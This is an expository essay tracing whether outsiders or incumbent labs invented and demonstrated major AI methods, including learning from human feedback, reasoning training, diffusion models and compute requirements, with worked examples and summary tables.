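A model that only predicts text may answer a question with more questions, since web pages often do. Learning from human feedback corrects this with a second network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the people's choices:

chance of preferring *A* to *B* = *e*^(score of *A*) ÷ (*e*^(score of *A*) + *e*^(score of *B*))

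If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, the network predicts that people will prefer *A* 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward) then pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers.

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that neural networks could learn tasks from human judgments. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in Paris had earlier tried the same basic approach on much smaller problems. The invention therefore has academic roots, but the researchers who made it work on harder tasks were at DeepMind, a clear incumbent, and OpenAI, whose status as an incumbent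 is debatable. Their main motive was safety. They wanted a way to train systems for goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Training the largest version added about 65 petaflop/s-days to the 3,640 already used to train GPT-3, an increase of less than 2%.

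An outsider might have managed the small version, since a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion weights took only 27.5 petaflop/s-days to pretrain. Hiring the contractors may have been as big an obstacle as the computing. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, credit OpenAI's paper with instruction tuning, the practice of training a model to do as people ask. Google had published FLAN, a version without human comparisons, in September 2021.

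### From worked examples to o1

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering. Without any further training, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model on a set of school maths problems from 18% to 57%.

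The trick helped only very large models, and PaLM was the largest in the comparison. Training it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). By 2022, an outsider who could never have afforded to train such a large model could probably still have made the discovery, because Wei and colleagues found a similar improvement in GPT-3, which anyone could use for a small fee.

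Written reasoning is also useful for training. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had a model attempt many problems with written reasoning, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. On a test of common sense, their model, which had 6 billion weights, did about as well as a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and had been through ordinary training on the same test.

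OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, showed what reinforcement learning on reasoning could do at scale. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, it averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Its scores rose steadily with more training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI didn't publish the method or the cost. OpenAI gets the credit for the demonstration, but the invention is harder to assign because *STaR*, which came partly from a university, had already combined written reasoning with rewards for right answers in a simple form.

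### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that roughly matched o1 on mathematics, together with an account of how it had trained it. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had been buying GPUs for years. Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3, a model they had already pretrained. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, typically 16, and a program checked which were right. The training signal for each answer was:

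(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. This training raised an early version, R1-Zero, from 16% to 71% on the olympiad qualifying exam without any examples of human reasoning. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the final R1 also learned from some written examples.

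DeepSeek released the costs in two parts, for V3 in December 2024 and for R1 in a *Nature* paper the following September. Both assume a rental price of $2 an hour for each of its H800 chips:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making written examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The reasoning training therefore cost $294,000 for someone who already had V3, or almost $5.9 million including V3. DeepSeek says the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also leaves out the price of the computers. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, more than 5,000 times the cost of the reasoning runs. That estimate is uncertain and includes machines that the hedge fund also used, but the whole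 programme clearly cost far more than the training runs.

DeepSeek fits neither label well. It had far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, but with thousands of GPUs and nearly 200 authors on its R1 paper, it was much larger than the team in a basement that Yudkowsky imagined. It also had the advantage of knowing from o1 that the approach worked. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, had already published a model trained with rewards for checkable answers in November 2024, though with smaller gains. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model trained with a similar method in the same week as R1. Once o1 was public, several laboratories with moderate resources could work out how to build something like it.

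### Candidates since 2025

AI systems have improved enormously since R1, but it is hard to point to a new basic method. The obvious candidate is the training of agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, but this extends the method used to train o1. OpenAI said that Deep Research, a research agent it released in February 2025, relied on the same reinforcement learning methods as o1. The difference is that the model now gets its reward after a long series of actions and not just a written argument. Scott Alexander's 2026 list of landmarks likewise has nothing later than o1's generation.

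Some alternatives do change the basic method. Inception, a start-up founded by university researchers, released a language model in 2025 that uses diffusion to produce many words at once, and Google showed an experimental one a few months later. Sapient's puzzle-solving network also changes the basic method. None of these has yet become the base for most leading systems, as the definition requires, though attention wouldn't have met that requirement after one year either.

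Secrecy makes it harder to tell where recent advances originated. Google published the transformer in full, but OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, and outsiders learned how such a model could be trained only when DeepSeek and others published their own versions. A laboratory could already be using the next major method without outsiders knowing.

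## Who invented diffusion models

Image generation is a good test of the small-group view, because companies already led the field when the basic method changed. In 2019 the best-known image generators were Nvidia's StyleGAN and DeepMind's BigGAN. By 2022 most of the leading new systems instead used diffusion, which university researchers had invented and done most of the work needed to make competitive.

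### Generative adversarial networks

StyleGAN and BigGAN were both generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method that also came from a university. At the University of Montreal, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates the probability, *D*, that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity:

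average of log *D*(real image) + average of log(1 − *D*(generated image))

The program alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise this quantity and adjusting the generator to lower it. In theory, training ends when the generated images match the real ones so well that the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half.

In practice, either network can get too far ahead of the other. Early in training, the fakes are poor and the discriminator rejects them easily. If it gives a fake a 1% chance of being real (*D* = 0.01), a small improvement in the fake hardly changes log(1 − *D*), so the generator gets almost no guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log *D*, which changes about 100 times as much at that point. If the generator instead trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, it may produce little besides a few images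 that pass as real. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", and researchers now call it mode collapse.

The Montreal group didn't claim its images were better than those from existing methods. It ran the experiments on publicly funded Canadian computers, though Google paid for Ian Goodfellow's fellowship. Companies later made GANs much larger and better, but training remained delicate.

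### How diffusion works

Diffusion avoids the contest by giving a single network a fixed task, which is to estimate the noise in a noisy image. The standard version comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They scaled each pixel to a value between −1 and 1 and added noise in 1,000 steps. Each step follows the same formula:

new value = √(1 − β) × old value + √β × ε

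Here ε is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the program draws a new one for every pixel. The number β sets how much noise to add, and rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Multiplying the old value by slightly less than 1 stops the values from spreading out as the noise builds up. Suppose that a pixel has the value 0.5, β is 0.01 and ε happens to be −0.8:

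√0.99 × 0.5 + √0.01 × (−0.8) = 0.4975 − 0.08 ≈ 0.42

After all 1,000 steps, the original value has a weight of less than 1% and the image is almost pure noise.

The program doesn't have to go through the steps one at a time during training. Adding bell-curve noise repeatedly has the same effect as adding a larger amount once, so it can jump straight to any step *t*:

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ × *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

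In this formula *x*₀ is the original pixel, *x*ₜ is the noisy one, and ᾱₜ is what you get by multiplying together the values of 1 − β for every step up to *t*. At step 250, ᾱₜ is about 0.52. With ε at −0.8 again, a pixel that started at 0.5 becomes 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.69 × (−0.8), or about −0.19. The network receives the whole noisy image and the step number, and predicts ε for each pixel. Training reduces a simple measure of error, or loss:

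loss = average of (ε − predicted ε)²

If the network predicts −0.7 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.01.

To make a new image, the program starts with random noise and treats it as step 1,000. The network predicts the noise, and the program removes a small part of it, adds a little fresh noise, then repeats this for each step down to the first. Removing all the noise at once would give a blur, because many different images could produce the same very noisy image, and the network's prediction is roughly their average. Ho and colleagues found that large features appear first and details last. The process is slow because each image takes 1,000 runs of the network, while a GAN needs only one.

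### Ink in water

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) borrowed the idea behind diffusion models from the physics of systems that haven't yet settled down, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. Three of the four researchers worked at Stanford and one at the University of California, Berkeley. They relied on a mathematical result from 1949 that if each forward step adds little enough noise, the backward step that removes it has the same form. A network then only has to learn the average and spread of a bell curve for each backward step, which is far easier than describing all realistic images at once.

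They already used 1,000 steps for most of their image experiments. They judged the results by calculating the probability the trained model assigned to images it hadn't seen. On handwritten digits, diffusion scored 317 bits and the Montreal GAN 325, where higher is better. Diffusion set a record on artificial pictures of overlapping circles. The two methods started out roughly level by this measure, although Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that the estimate used for the digits works badly on complex images.

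### Stanford and Berkeley again

Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford reached a similar method by another route. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), they trained a network to estimate the score, which is the direction to change each pixel to make an image more probable. A program that starts from random pixels and keeps moving in that direction, with some randomness, should end up with a realistic image.

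But real images make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so the network has almost no examples to learn from where the program starts. Song and Ermon solved this by adding ten different levels of noise to the training images, which spread the images out. To generate an image, the program took 100 steps at the heaviest level, then 100 at the next, and so on. With a single light level of noise, the method didn't produce reasonable images.

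Song and Ermon tested their model on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs only 32 pixels wide. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image-recognition network to compare the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Their model scored 25.3, close to a good GAN at 21.7 but well behind BigGAN at 14.7, which had the advantage of category labels.

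Ho and colleagues, all at Berkeley, then connected the two approaches by showing that training a network to predict the noise in the 2015 process is almost the same as training it to estimate Song and Ermon's score. Their model's FID on CIFAR-10 was 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of Nvidia's latest GAN trained without labels. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the two approaches as the same recipe with different prediction targets. This overlap makes it hard to name a single inventor, but all the main candidates worked at universities.

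The demonstration is easier to dispute. Tiny photographs are not a very demanding test, and on larger pictures of bedrooms Ho and colleagues scored 4.90, worse than StyleGAN's 2.65. In 2021 OpenAI's diffusion model ADM beat BigGAN on ImageNet, 3.85 to 6.95. Someone who thinks a demonstration requires larger and more varied photographs would credit OpenAI, by then an incumbent. The same issue came up with DanNet and AlexNet, but those both came from university groups, whereas for diffusion it determines whether an outsider or an incumbent gets the credit.

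### Why it took five years

The 2015 group released its code, so anyone could have improved the method long before 2020. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), the method lay dormant until two graduate students made the necessary technical advances.

Computing power was probably not the main obstacle. The formula in the 2015 paper splits into a separate term for each step, and each term needs only the original image and one noisy version of it. A program can therefore pick steps at random during training, as Ho and colleagues did. Song and Ermon thought the program had to simulate thousands of steps, and that the method scaled badly as a result. They also trained their own model on just two desktop graphics cards.

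Ho and colleagues needed more computing power, but not an extraordinary amount. Their CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours to train on Google chips that they considered similar to eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, or about 3.5 GPU-days. Even if a V100 did the work of twenty graphics cards from 2014, the model would have taken about 70 GPU-days on those older cards. Google's 2014 translation system took about 400. Any large company could have trained the CIFAR-10 model in 2015, and a well-equipped university might have managed it too. Faster chips probably still helped by making it practical to try many versions.

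The evidence for a missing technical step is much better, because Ho and colleagues tested several versions of the method with the same kind of network. The version closest to the 2015 recipe, in which the network also learned the spread of each backward step, had an FID of 23.7. Fixing the spread in advance improved this to 13.2. Predicting the noise made little difference on its own, but combining it with the simple loss brought the FID down to 3.17. They needed both changes, because the simple loss made training unstable when the network predicted the average of the next step instead of the noise.

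The simple loss works better because the original formula gives too much weight to nearly clean images. With the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used, it counts an error at step 2 about fifty times as heavily as the same error at step 250. The network then uses much of its capacity to remove noise too faint to see. The simple loss weights every step equally, so training concentrates more on the harder task of finding shapes in heavy noise. But it gives slightly worse results on the probability measure that the 2015 group used, so a researcher trying to improve that measure would have had a reason to reject the change that mattered most.

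The 2020 network also contained parts that didn't exist when the 2015 paper came out. Its overall design, the U-Net, appeared a few months after that paper. The network also used attention and marked the step number the way the transformer marks word positions. Some of the delay was therefore due to the need for progress elsewhere, including at Google. Ho and colleagues didn't test the new loss on a 2015 network, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on these parts.

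It is harder to judge whether researchers neglected diffusion. GANs were improving quickly and probably drew people away, but researchers hadn't abandoned the idea altogether. In 2017 two groups with members in Montreal published related methods that also learned to turn noise into images step by step. One group included Yoshua Bengio and Surya Ganguli, and Ganguli had helped to invent diffusion in 2015. Song and Ermon observed that such methods tended to produce blurry images, which suggests that capable people were working on the idea but hadn't found how to make it work well.

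Pascal Vincent of Montreal published the link between removing noise and estimating the score in 2011. Much of the mathematics behind the 2020 advance was therefore available from the start, and if more people had worked on the problem, they might have put it together sooner. The papers most strongly support the explanation that a technical step was missing, and neglect is a likely reason it stayed missing for so long. This history is fairly good evidence for the small-group view, because the large laboratories had the published method and more than enough computing power for five years, but three people at Berkeley found the version that worked.

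### Latent diffusion

Larger images still took a lot of compute. The strongest diffusion models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 GPU to train, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Four of its five authors were at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, and the fifth, Patrick Esser, was at Runway, a start-up that makes video tools.

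Their solution was to compress the images first. One network learns to turn a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid with three numbers at each point, and to turn the grid back into an image. The grid has one-sixteenth as many numbers as the image. A second network carries out diffusion on the grid. Compression removes fine detail that people barely notice, so the diffusion network can mainly model what the picture shows. Researchers can also train the first network once and reuse it. To let people describe the image they wanted, Rombach and colleagues used attention to connect the diffusion network to a transformer that processed the text.

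The new model scored 3.60 on ImageNet, slightly better than ADM. On pictures made from captions, it scored 12.6 with 1.45 billion weights, while OpenAI's GLIDE scored 12.2 with 6 billion. OpenAI and Google were already using diffusion, and the start-up Stability AI soon backed a larger version of the Munich model. Latent diffusion was more an improvement to diffusion than a new method, but it let groups with little hardware use diffusion too.

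| Paper | Institutions | Hardware | FID | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2015) | Stanford, Berkeley | Not reported | None (the measure dates from 2017) | US Navy, Khan Academy, private foundations |
| Song and Ermon (2019) | Stanford | Two Titan XP GPUs | 25.3 on CIFAR-10 | Toyota Research Institute, US science and military agencies |
| Ho and colleagues (2020) | Berkeley | Google TPU v3-8, similar to eight V100s | 3.17 on CIFAR-10 | US Navy and National Science Foundation; Google supplied the chips |
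| Rombach and colleagues (2021) | Munich, Heidelberg, Runway | One A100 GPU for most models, eight V100s for filling in missing parts | 3.60 on ImageNet | German economics ministry and research foundation |

Ho and colleagues were slightly less independent than the label "outsider" suggests, because Google supplied their chips through a programme that gives researchers access to its hardware. The result that beat Nvidia's GAN came from a model of small images, which the group could have trained by renting similar GPUs for half a day. Free chips would have mattered more for the larger images, which took much longer, with the main bedroom model needing nearly 13 days.

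## What counts of papers and models show

Eight shifts are too few to establish a pattern. Several research groups have instead sorted thousands of papers, or hundreds of models, by where their authors worked. Companies are far ahead on models and well ahead on citations, while universities lead on some measures of originality.

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. They separated teams that worked only at universities, only at companies, or at both, and called a paper highly cited if its citations over five years put it in the top 10% for its year. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were about 74% more likely to be highly cited than those by university teams.

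Company papers may be cited more because their authors were better known or worked in bigger teams. Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, the authors' seniority and citation records, the year and the subfield, which reduced the citation gap between company and university papers by only about 30%. But company teams also cite other company teams unusually often, while university teams cite both more evenly, so some of the gap may reflect differences in what each group reads.

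The difference is much larger for models. Liang and colleagues also looked at 173 notable language and vision models. Around 2012 most of the leading ones still came from universities, but in 2022 company teams produced 25 and university teams two. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, counts 95 notable models in 2025. Companies released 87 of them (91.6%), including 19 from OpenAI. One came from a university, five from collaborations and two from other organisations.

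### Why models are a poor measure of ideas

The AI Index takes its models from Epoch AI's database, where a model can count as notable for reasons other than originality. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, any model that cost more than $1 million to train qualifies, so a company can get a model onto the list through spending alone.

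A model also combines many inventions, but counting models gives whoever trained it credit for all of them. OpenAI's count of 19 models for 2025 does not mean it found 19 new basic methods. The attention network of 2014 could add at most one model to the universities' total, even though most language models since have relied on its central idea.

By contrast, Stanford HAI reports that universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024 and companies 11.5%. Universities also wrote the most papers among each year's 100 most cited, while the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That fall was probably mostly due to companies publishing less about their work rather than having fewer good ideas, since their models kept improving. In 2025, developers didn't release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models.

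### Taking language models apart

Tracing each part of a finished model to its source is more informative. Cottier and colleagues did this for the ten language models trained with the most compute among those publicly documented by June 2023. These included Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA, but not GPT-4, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough about it. They took a list of inventions from a survey of the field, looked for the earliest paper on each one, and checked which models used it.

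| Company | Inventions | Times the ten models used them |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

This is good evidence that Google contributed more to these models than any other company. But it doesn't show how companies compare with universities, because Cottier and colleagues were ranking companies and left out inventions that came only from universities, such as Adam. Their list of 26 inventions includes the transformer but not attention or backpropagation, which the transformer depends on. They also dropped weight decay, a common way to stop weights from growing too large, because they couldn't determine where it came from. They warn that their choices of inventions, origins and models are "somewhat arbitrary".

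One of the inventions they credit to Google is layer normalisation. The totals that enter a layer can drift up or down during training, which makes learning unstable. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of those totals and divides by their standard deviation. Totals of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do totals of 20, 40 and 60. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the method in *Layer Normalization* (2016). Ba and Kiros listed only the University of Toronto as their affiliation, while Hinton listed both Toronto and Google.

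Google gets the credit because Cottier and colleagues counted any invention with a company affiliation. Other reasonable rules would classify the paper differently. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, assign each author to the first institution listed, which would make this a university paper. Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia. Hinton was one of three authors (33%), so the paper would be a collaboration only if he counted as a Google employee.

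Crediting layer normalisation to Toronto instead of Google would not change the ranking of companies. Even if all ten models used it, Google would still have 45 uses, more than twice OpenAI's total. But the choice matters a lot for the question of whether outsiders produce the important ideas.

Automatic records can be worse. OpenAlex, the database Cottier and colleagues used to count citations, attributed the AlexNet paper to OpenAI, which didn't exist when the paper came out in 2012. A journal had reprinted it in 2017, when Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The database also mixed up the authors' affiliations, listing Sutskever at Google and Hinton at OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues noticed and removed the entry by hand, but AlexNet was one of the most cited papers in their data, and errors in less famous papers are harder to spot.

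### Novelty and disruption

Citations measure attention, and a paper can attract a lot of it without being very original. Liang and colleagues therefore used two other measures, which gave opposite results. One was disruption, which they scored much as Wu, Wang and Evans did, by checking whether later work cites a paper without also citing its references. Company papers scored 42% higher on average than university papers.

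The other was novelty, which they measured from a paper's reference list. They took every pair of journals or conferences that the paper cited and compared how often that pair appeared together with how often it would by chance:

*z* = (actual number − number expected by chance) ÷ standard deviation

If two journals would appear together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, but actually appear together 40 times, *z* is −3 and the pair is unusual. A paper's novelty depends on the most unusual tenth of its pairs. With the sign reversed so that higher scores mean more novelty, the median university paper in 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. This is a ratio of scores, and doesn't mean that universities had 2.8 times as many new ideas. University teams still scored higher after adjustments for team size, seniority and subfield.

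This measure gives higher scores to papers that combine distant fields. One of the highest-scoring papers in the data applied Bayesian neural networks to chest X-rays, an unusual combination but hardly a new basis for the field. The transformer paper mostly cited work on machine learning and translation, so it would probably look conventional. The 2015 diffusion paper borrowed from physics and might score higher. A method can change the whole field whether its paper cites distant fields or mostly nearby ones.

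Disruption is closer to what people mean by a paradigm shift, since it measures how far work replaces its predecessors. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies score well because they often propose new network designs that make older ones obsolete. Many such designs are still improvements within a method. The score also depends on accurate records. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't detect when later papers also cite those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether such papers explain an apparent decline in disruption across science.

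Zhao and colleagues measured novelty without using citations. They collected 17,783 papers from three language-processing conferences and 25,305 US patents, all from 2000 to 2022, and extracted the methods, tools, datasets and measures each one mentioned. They used a language model trained on scientific text to turn each term into a list of numbers, with very different lists for unrelated terms. A document's novelty was the share of its pairs of terms that fell among the most distant 10%. For example, a paper with 35 terms has 595 pairs and would score about 0.10 if 60 of them were that far apart.

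The average scores were almost the same, at 0.101 for university papers and 0.099 for company papers. After adjustments, university papers had 23% higher odds of being among the most novel tenth, which would turn a 10% chance into about 12%, but this difference was only marginally significant. The difference was clearer for patents, where the odds were 45% higher for universities, but universities held just 470 of the patents, compared with nearly 21,700 for companies. Companies made more unusual combinations involving datasets, perhaps because they had more data.

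The universities' large lead in the first study nearly disappears in the second. The two studies use different measures and cover different fields and years, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked their scores against expert judgment. Universities may well be somewhat more original on average, but these studies don't show that they are much more likely to produce the next paradigm.

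### Researchers who move to companies

Comparisons of universities and companies also tend to treat their researchers as separate groups, although many work at one and then the other. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to companies. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives an estimate from the same research that, among researchers about five years into their careers, the most cited were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations.

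After researchers moved to companies, their papers tended to become less novel and less cited. That could mean companies direct people towards safer work. But researchers hired after an unusually successful paper will often do less well next time, wherever they work.

Much of their work may also no longer appear in papers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that used employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Those who moved permanently from a university to a company wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average and filed 530% more patents. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates that moves to top technology firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

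Miserocchi and colleagues also compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points. Companies therefore hire people partly because they have already succeeded elsewhere. An outsider who has a good idea may work for a company by the time they have their next one, which is then counted as the company's.

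### The outsiders nobody remembers

For every Paul Werbos or Kunihiko Fukushima, there may have been hundreds of people with equally unusual ideas that failed, and no list of those people exists. A history of successful inventions can therefore show what share came from outsiders, but not how likely an outsider was to succeed.

The number of papers gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted 44,832 AI papers that researchers posted online in 2025. Suppose that ten of them turn out to be breakthroughs, split equally between universities and companies:

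| | University teams | Company teams |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 |
| Breakthroughs (imaginary) | 5 | 5 |
| Breakthroughs per 10,000 papers | 2.7 | 19.3 |

An equal split would make a company paper about seven times as likely to be a breakthrough. For the two rates to match, universities would have to produce seven of every eight. (The figures leave out 7,441 papers by mixed teams and 16,462 that Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't classify. In a sample of 50 from the unclassified group, 62% came from universities alone and only about 8% from companies alone, so including them would barely change the ratio.)

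The rate per paper probably makes companies look better than they are, because they can leave weak results unpublished, whereas a student usually needs to publish something. Companies also have failures that outsiders never hear about, so the record is incomplete on both sides.

Which figure matters depends on whether the forecast is about small groups as a whole or about one particular group. If 1,000 small groups each had a 0.1% chance of finding the next paradigm in a given year, and five large laboratories each had a 4% chance, the small groups would average one discovery a year and the laboratories 0.2. Small groups would then make five out of every six discoveries, although each laboratory would be 40 times as likely to succeed as any one small group. Byrnes could therefore be right that a small group will find the next method, even if any particular group, such as Sapient, is unlikely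 to be the one. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown because nobody has counted the groups that tried.

### Origins of the eight shifts

The eight cases at least show how much the answer depends on whether we look at inventions or demonstrations. Outsiders have a clear claim to inventing backpropagation, convolutional networks, learning from human feedback and diffusion. Google has the best claim to inventing language pretraining, and the other three inventions are open to argument. Outsiders have a clear claim to only one demonstration, that of deep networks on GPUs. Incumbents made five of the others, and two are disputed.

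These totals count OpenAI as an incumbent throughout. Counting it as an outsider until Microsoft invested in 2019 would reclassify only the demonstration of learning from human feedback, as joint work between an outsider (OpenAI) and an incumbent (DeepMind).

| Shift | Invention | Demonstration | How the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970–1986: Helsinki, Harvard, San Diego (outsiders) | 1989: Bell Labs (incumbent), if reading postal digits counts | Outsider for invention, incumbent for demonstration |
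| Convolutional networks | 1979: NHK (outsider) | 1989: Bell Labs (incumbent) | Outsider for invention, incumbent for demonstration |
| Deep networks on GPUs | 2006: Microsoft (incumbent), or 2010: Lugano (outsider) | 2011: Lugano, or 2012: Toronto (both outsiders) | Outsider for both, unless Microsoft's early work counts as the invention |
| Attention and transformers | 2014: Bremen and Montreal (outsiders), or 2017: Google (incumbent) | 2017: Google (incumbent) | Incumbent for both, unless attention counts as the invention |
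| Large-scale language pretraining | 2015: Google (incumbent) | 2018: Howard and Ruder (outsiders), or 2020: OpenAI (incumbent) | Incumbent for both if the shift was to models that work from a prompt |
| Learning from human feedback | Before 2017: Paris (outsiders) | 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind (incumbents) | Outsider for invention, incumbent for demonstration |
| Diffusion | 2015: Stanford and Berkeley (outsiders) | 2020: Berkeley (outsider), or 2021: OpenAI (incumbent) | Outsider for both, unless the demonstration needs larger photographs |
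| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 2022: Stanford and Google (joint) | 2024: OpenAI (incumbent) | Shared for invention, incumbent for demonstration |

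## How much computing power the inventions needed and who gained from them

A modern language model combines the transformer with dozens of smaller inventions, such as ways to split text into tokens, keep training stable and divide the work among thousands of chips. Developing a method requires testing it, so the computing needed for the tests limits who can take part. But a method that needs little computing to test may be far more valuable to an organisation with many chips than to the group that invented it.

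### Thirty-six inventions

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computing power it took to develop 36 inventions used in pretraining. Peter Barnett, who works at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, took the inventions from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models that Meta and DeepSeek had built on. He chose these models because they were the best open ones when they came out and their developers had explained the training in detail. His list therefore contains methods that companies used, which may not be the ones researchers cited most.

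For each invention, Barnett used the original paper to add up the FLOP for every model its authors had trained, sometimes asking them for missing figures. He also recorded their hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that all their chips could perform. The two measures can differ widely. ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory over many chips, doesn't change the arithmetic of training, so a few training steps were enough to check it. The test used negligible FLOP but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 inventions used negligible FLOP.

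Barnett puts the transformer paper at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is more than Vaswani and colleagues' own figure because it includes all the versions they reported, not just the larger final model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and might do useful work 40% of the time:

4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its similar chips, that would cost about $56. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments on how to divide computing between model size and data took about 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same chip more than eight years.

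Barnett found that total FLOP per invention grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding the nine inventions that needed negligible FLOP. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of a typical invention, measured by total FLOP, roughly doubled annually.

### How many would have fitted under a cap

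Barnett then asked how many of the inventions researchers could still have made with limited computing power. Capping it at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Eighteen of the 36 inventions took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about a month. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23, and 13 of those used less computing power than eight H100s could supply.

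A small group faces both limits at once, though, and many of the inventions that needed few operations needed a lot of chips. Only 10 to 12 of the 36 took less than 10²¹ FLOP and would also have fitted on eight H100s. (The range reflects one borderline case and one missing figure.)

The overall share covers both old and recent inventions, but most of those that needed little compute are old. None of the eight from 2024 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²². If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median invention in 2028 to use about 1,000 H100s and, among inventions whose FLOP aren't negligible, about 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation would take 1,000 H100s about a month and cost roughly $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up could pay this, but most university groups couldn't. 10²⁴ FLOP is still 10 to 100 times less than companies used to train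 frontier models in 2025.

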